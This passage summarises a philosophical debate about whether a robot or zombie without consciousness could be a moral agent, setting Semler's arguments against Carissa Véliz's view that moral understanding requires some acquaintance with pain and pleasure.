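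Acting for moral reasons takes more than knowing about them. Suppose taking the quicker of two routes home would injure a bystander. A moral agent has to notice this, treat it as a reason to take the longer route, and be able to choose differently if the facts change. Semler sees no reason the robot couldn't do all of this. Emotions often help people notice what matters, but they can also mislead, and people sometimes do the right thing without feeling drawn to it.

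The philosopher Carissa Véliz replies that a moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain, but must have some idea of what pain and pleasure are like. Semler asks why a little experience should make so much difference. Having been sad doesn't tell someone what severe depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, yet we can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer. Semler admits that this doesn't prove her case, since the people in these examples have all felt something, and no known being has moral understanding without consciousness. Her claim that such a being is possible is therefore partly speculative, and she thinks her opponents need to explain what experience adds.

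Semler illustrates the possibility with a zombie that harms someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Many philosophers, though, think that anything organised exactly like a conscious person would have to be conscious. If they are right, zombies are impossible, and a robot that matched us in every function would feel something. Even then, an agent could have beliefs, pursue aims and correct its mistakes without being conscious, unless those abilities depend on the same functions that make a person conscious.
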